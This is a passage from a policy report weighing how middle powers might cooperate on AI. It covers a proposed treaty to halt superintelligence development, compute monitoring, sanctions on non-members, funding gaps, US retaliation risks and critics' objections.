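*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by the same team, proposes a binding agreement that would begin without the United States or China. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. A government could sign without having to confront a superpower or bear most of the burden until then.

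The table tests some possible founding groups, using rounded figures for 2025 and converting economic output at market exchange rates.

| Signatories | Share of output | Share of people | Would the treaty start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Japan, United Kingdom, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| The first group plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh | 34% | 24% | Yes |
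| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh | 8% | 32% | No |

Neither rich nor poor countries could start the treaty on their own. India would be the most valuable recruit, but it would be hard to persuade because it insists on national freedom in AI. Without India, the rich countries would need several other populous states to join.

### What members would monitor

The treaty would borrow its approach to monitoring from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI says that building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, whoever built it.

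The MIRI agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Companies could keep using existing models. Owners would have to put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a monitored site, and inspectors would check how it was used. At the rate assumed earlier for a data centre, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would also restrict research into getting more from each chip, which could otherwise make the training limit useless.

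MIRI designed these rules for a group led by the United States and China. A treaty that started with middle powers would at first give its inspectors access to less than a fifth of the world's AI compute. They could look for new data centres in satellite images and estimate electricity use, but they could not see what developers in the United States or China were training their models to do.

Members would also have to restrict their own AI development first. France's Mistral and several South Korean companies could no longer train large new models, so a government could not easily join both this treaty and a group that builds frontier AI.

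### How members would put pressure on outsiders

Treaty members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bars its members from trading certain chemicals with non-members. If non-members continued dangerous research, members would escalate to targeted sanctions, then a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation.

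Everyone would know in advance which research triggered which penalty, and all members would act together. That would make it harder for a superpower to punish the first country to impose sanctions.

Middle powers have experience running export controls. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, points out that Australia acts as the informal secretariat for the group controlling chemical and biological materials. France has a similar role in the missile group, and Japan in the nuclear group. But the United States helped found all three groups, and none was meant to restrain it.

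The treaty members' strongest leverage would be their place in the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could delay both superpowers' AI development by withholding chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips. The delay might last only a few years, though, because each superpower would try to build its own supply chain. The members would also lose their largest customers, and their cyber defence agencies would lose access to the best American models.

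In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, because the treaty would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack. Few governments would accept that claim today. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Both AI superpowers also have nuclear weapons, so an attack on their data centres could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

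### How the treaty would draw in Washington and Beijing

Countries that stayed outside would lose more with each new member. If one superpower eventually joined, the sanctions would also cut the other off from the first one's market and technology. According to the proposal, this could turn the contest between them into a race to join, since whichever joined first could isolate the other.

Whether that would work depends on how dangerous the superpowers think superintelligence is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that self-interest can favour a moratorium under certain conditions. A simpler calculation shows how outside pressure could affect the superpowers' choice.

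Suppose a superpower's rival has already stopped racing. For the superpower, winning the race is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and stopping is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is *q*, going ahead has an expected value of 100(1 − *q*) − 1,000*q*, or 100 − 1,100*q*. The superpower should go ahead only if it thinks *q* is below about 9%.

If the coalition's penalties reduce its payoff by 60, going ahead is worth 40 − 1,100*q*, and the threshold falls to about 3.6%. A government that put the danger at 1% would still go ahead unless the penalties reduced its payoff by at least 89. Sanctions can therefore sway a government that is already worried, but they would have to be very large to stop a confident one.

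A superpower has a harder time deciding to stop if its rival is still racing, because it may then lose. According to the proposal, even complete isolation may fail once a superpower thinks victory is close. Supporters of the proposal therefore need to recruit members early, when most governments still see the danger as remote.

### Money, rivalry and American retaliation

The less confrontational plans would still be expensive. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI, according to Brookings. The EU's tender for up to seven large AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories, is meant to raise at least €30 billion (about $35 billion), including up to €10 billion from governments. At that rate, the five companies would invest the same amount in about 18 days. The first gigafactories are unlikely to open before mid-2028.

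Brookings thinks its narrower plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than existEuropean funds can supply. If EU authorities promised to devote 1% of their purchasing to the group's products, that would bring in about €100 billion over five years, which would help a lot but not close the gap. World Trade Organization rules also limit how far governments can favour some foreign suppliers over others, with exceptions for security.

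European governments already compete over who will host data centres and whose companies will lead. France at first opposed the EU's joining Pax Silica. Japan and South Korea still distrust each other over technology transfer. GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* (2026) says in its summary that middle powers must first "figure out how to work together".

Nvidia's position would be harder to change. Mistral relies on its chips, and Noetra will too. The group could support Samsung and the new Japanese chipmaker Rapidus, or design cheaper chips for running finished models. Brookings accepts that none of these options would match the best American hardware.

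That dependence gives Washington ways to retaliate. Brookings expects that Washington could attach new conditions to chip licences, tighten cloud contracts, threaten tariffs on semiconductors or use its military alliances to discourage members. The exclusivity wording in the State Department's August draft is also broad enough to apply to a group of American allies.

Allies have resisted such pressure before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to European companies that were using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies' right to fulfil the contracts, and Washington lifted the sanctions that November. The allies had acted together and could make much of the equipment themselves, whereas a European data centre could not make its own replacement for an Nvidia chip.

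### What the critics say

Gideon Rachman, a Financial Times columnist, doubts the whole project. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), he argues that smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. He wrote in November, just after the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen without the middle powers.

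Supporters mostly accept that these countries are dependent on foreign suppliers, but see this as a reason to form a group. Brookings wants the group to start soon because switching suppliers will cost more once foreign systems run factories and hospitals. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle powers are stronger together. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) treats the fear of relying on others as a reason for hope, because it is leading more governments to look for trusted alternatives and support their own AI industries.

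These replies are a better answer to despair than to Rachman's warning about the near future. A cyber alliance can share warnings within weeks, but new suppliers take years to build. Until then, members would still depend on existing suppliers and would have to manage that dependence.

Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, objects that private companies, rather than states, are writing the rules of the AI era. If so, a group of governments might win a place in talks that decide little. The June cut-off showed that the US government can overrule these companies, but middle powers have less control over them. Their main leverage is setting conditions on access to their markets, and they have more of it when they set those conditions jointly.

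### Would poorer states gain?

The Brookings group would start with some of the world's richest countries. Brookings suggests adding Canada, India, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries later, and of these only India is not rich. Countries would get access according to what they contribute, which is fair among equals but offers little to a poor country such as Malawi. A poor country with cheap electricity could contribute that, but it might end up in what Modern Diplomacy calls a lower-value role, such as hosting data centres for others.

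Liu's small coalitions could suit states with some industry. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. A partner that depended on Vietnamese factories would have a reason to treat Vietnam well. But such a coalition would have no reason to include a country whose work is easy to replace.

The superintelligence treaty would give large developing countries the most bargaining power, since it could not start without some of them. They could ask for a fund, as China and India did before joining the ozone treaty. Without one, they would give up foreign AI services they cannot replace, to prevent a danger that richer countries created. But they would gain as much as anyone if the treaty worked.

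Groups formed around a single problem would be easier for poor states to join. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, quotes Carney's advice to build coalitions "issues by issue". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests groups of governments, researchers, civil society and AI companies that would agree on practical standards, such as standards for detecting deepfakes. Kenya could help write such a standard without paying for a data centre, but this would not get it any chips.

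### Would such a group serve American interests?

A stronger group of middle powers could help the United States even if Washington did not lead it. More factories for memory, materials and chips would make the allies less vulnerable to Chinese export bans. If members kept Chinese controllers out of their power grids and ports, as Brookings recommends, they would be doing for their own reasons what Washington has long asked for.

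Such a group would also give hesitant governments an alternative to the two blocs. They could turn to Japanese or European suppliers instead of Chinese open models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that the United States has a limited and probably shrinking period in which to shape how AI spreads, and that it needs to know what partners want for its strategy to last. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* finds gaps in the AI stack that a coalition needs to address.

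A group that neither superpower controlled could also provide the neutral inspectors that a safety agreement between them would need.

The opposing case is that such a group could weaken export controls. American pressure on China works partly because Washington can press the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments separately. If they decided together, they might refuse the next request, or trade with China on terms that Washington disliked. They would also need American chips and models less, so American threats would worry them less. Brookings expects the group to keep using Chinese companies' open models, which could benefit those companies too.

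Some Americans object to a separate group. Capri reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, rejects the middle-power approach and equates AI safety with victory for the United States and its allies. Capri notes that Palantir profits from the rivalry, but that does not make Karp wrong. If an American victory would make AI safer, a group that delayed it would do harm.

Europe's satellite navigation system, Galileo, gives some support to both sides of the argument. In December 2001 the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, urged NATO governments to consider the military risks of a rival to the American GPS. The Europeans went ahead, and in 2003 China agreed to put €200 million into the project. Washington then negotiated instead of trying to stop it, and in 2004 the United States and Europe agreed to make their signals compatible. Phones now use GPS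 and Galileo together, so a signal is still available if one fails. But Washington had been right to worry about who else might join, as Europe later shut China out of most of the work and China built its own system.

The effect on American interests would depend on the kind of group. Joint testing would do the United States almost no harm, while shared purchasing would lose its companies some sales. The superintelligence treaty would impose sanctions on American companies that kept racing. Those sanctions would seriously weaken American leverage over China if Beijing stayed outside the treaty too, but Americans would have much more to gain if the treaty persuaded both countries to stop.
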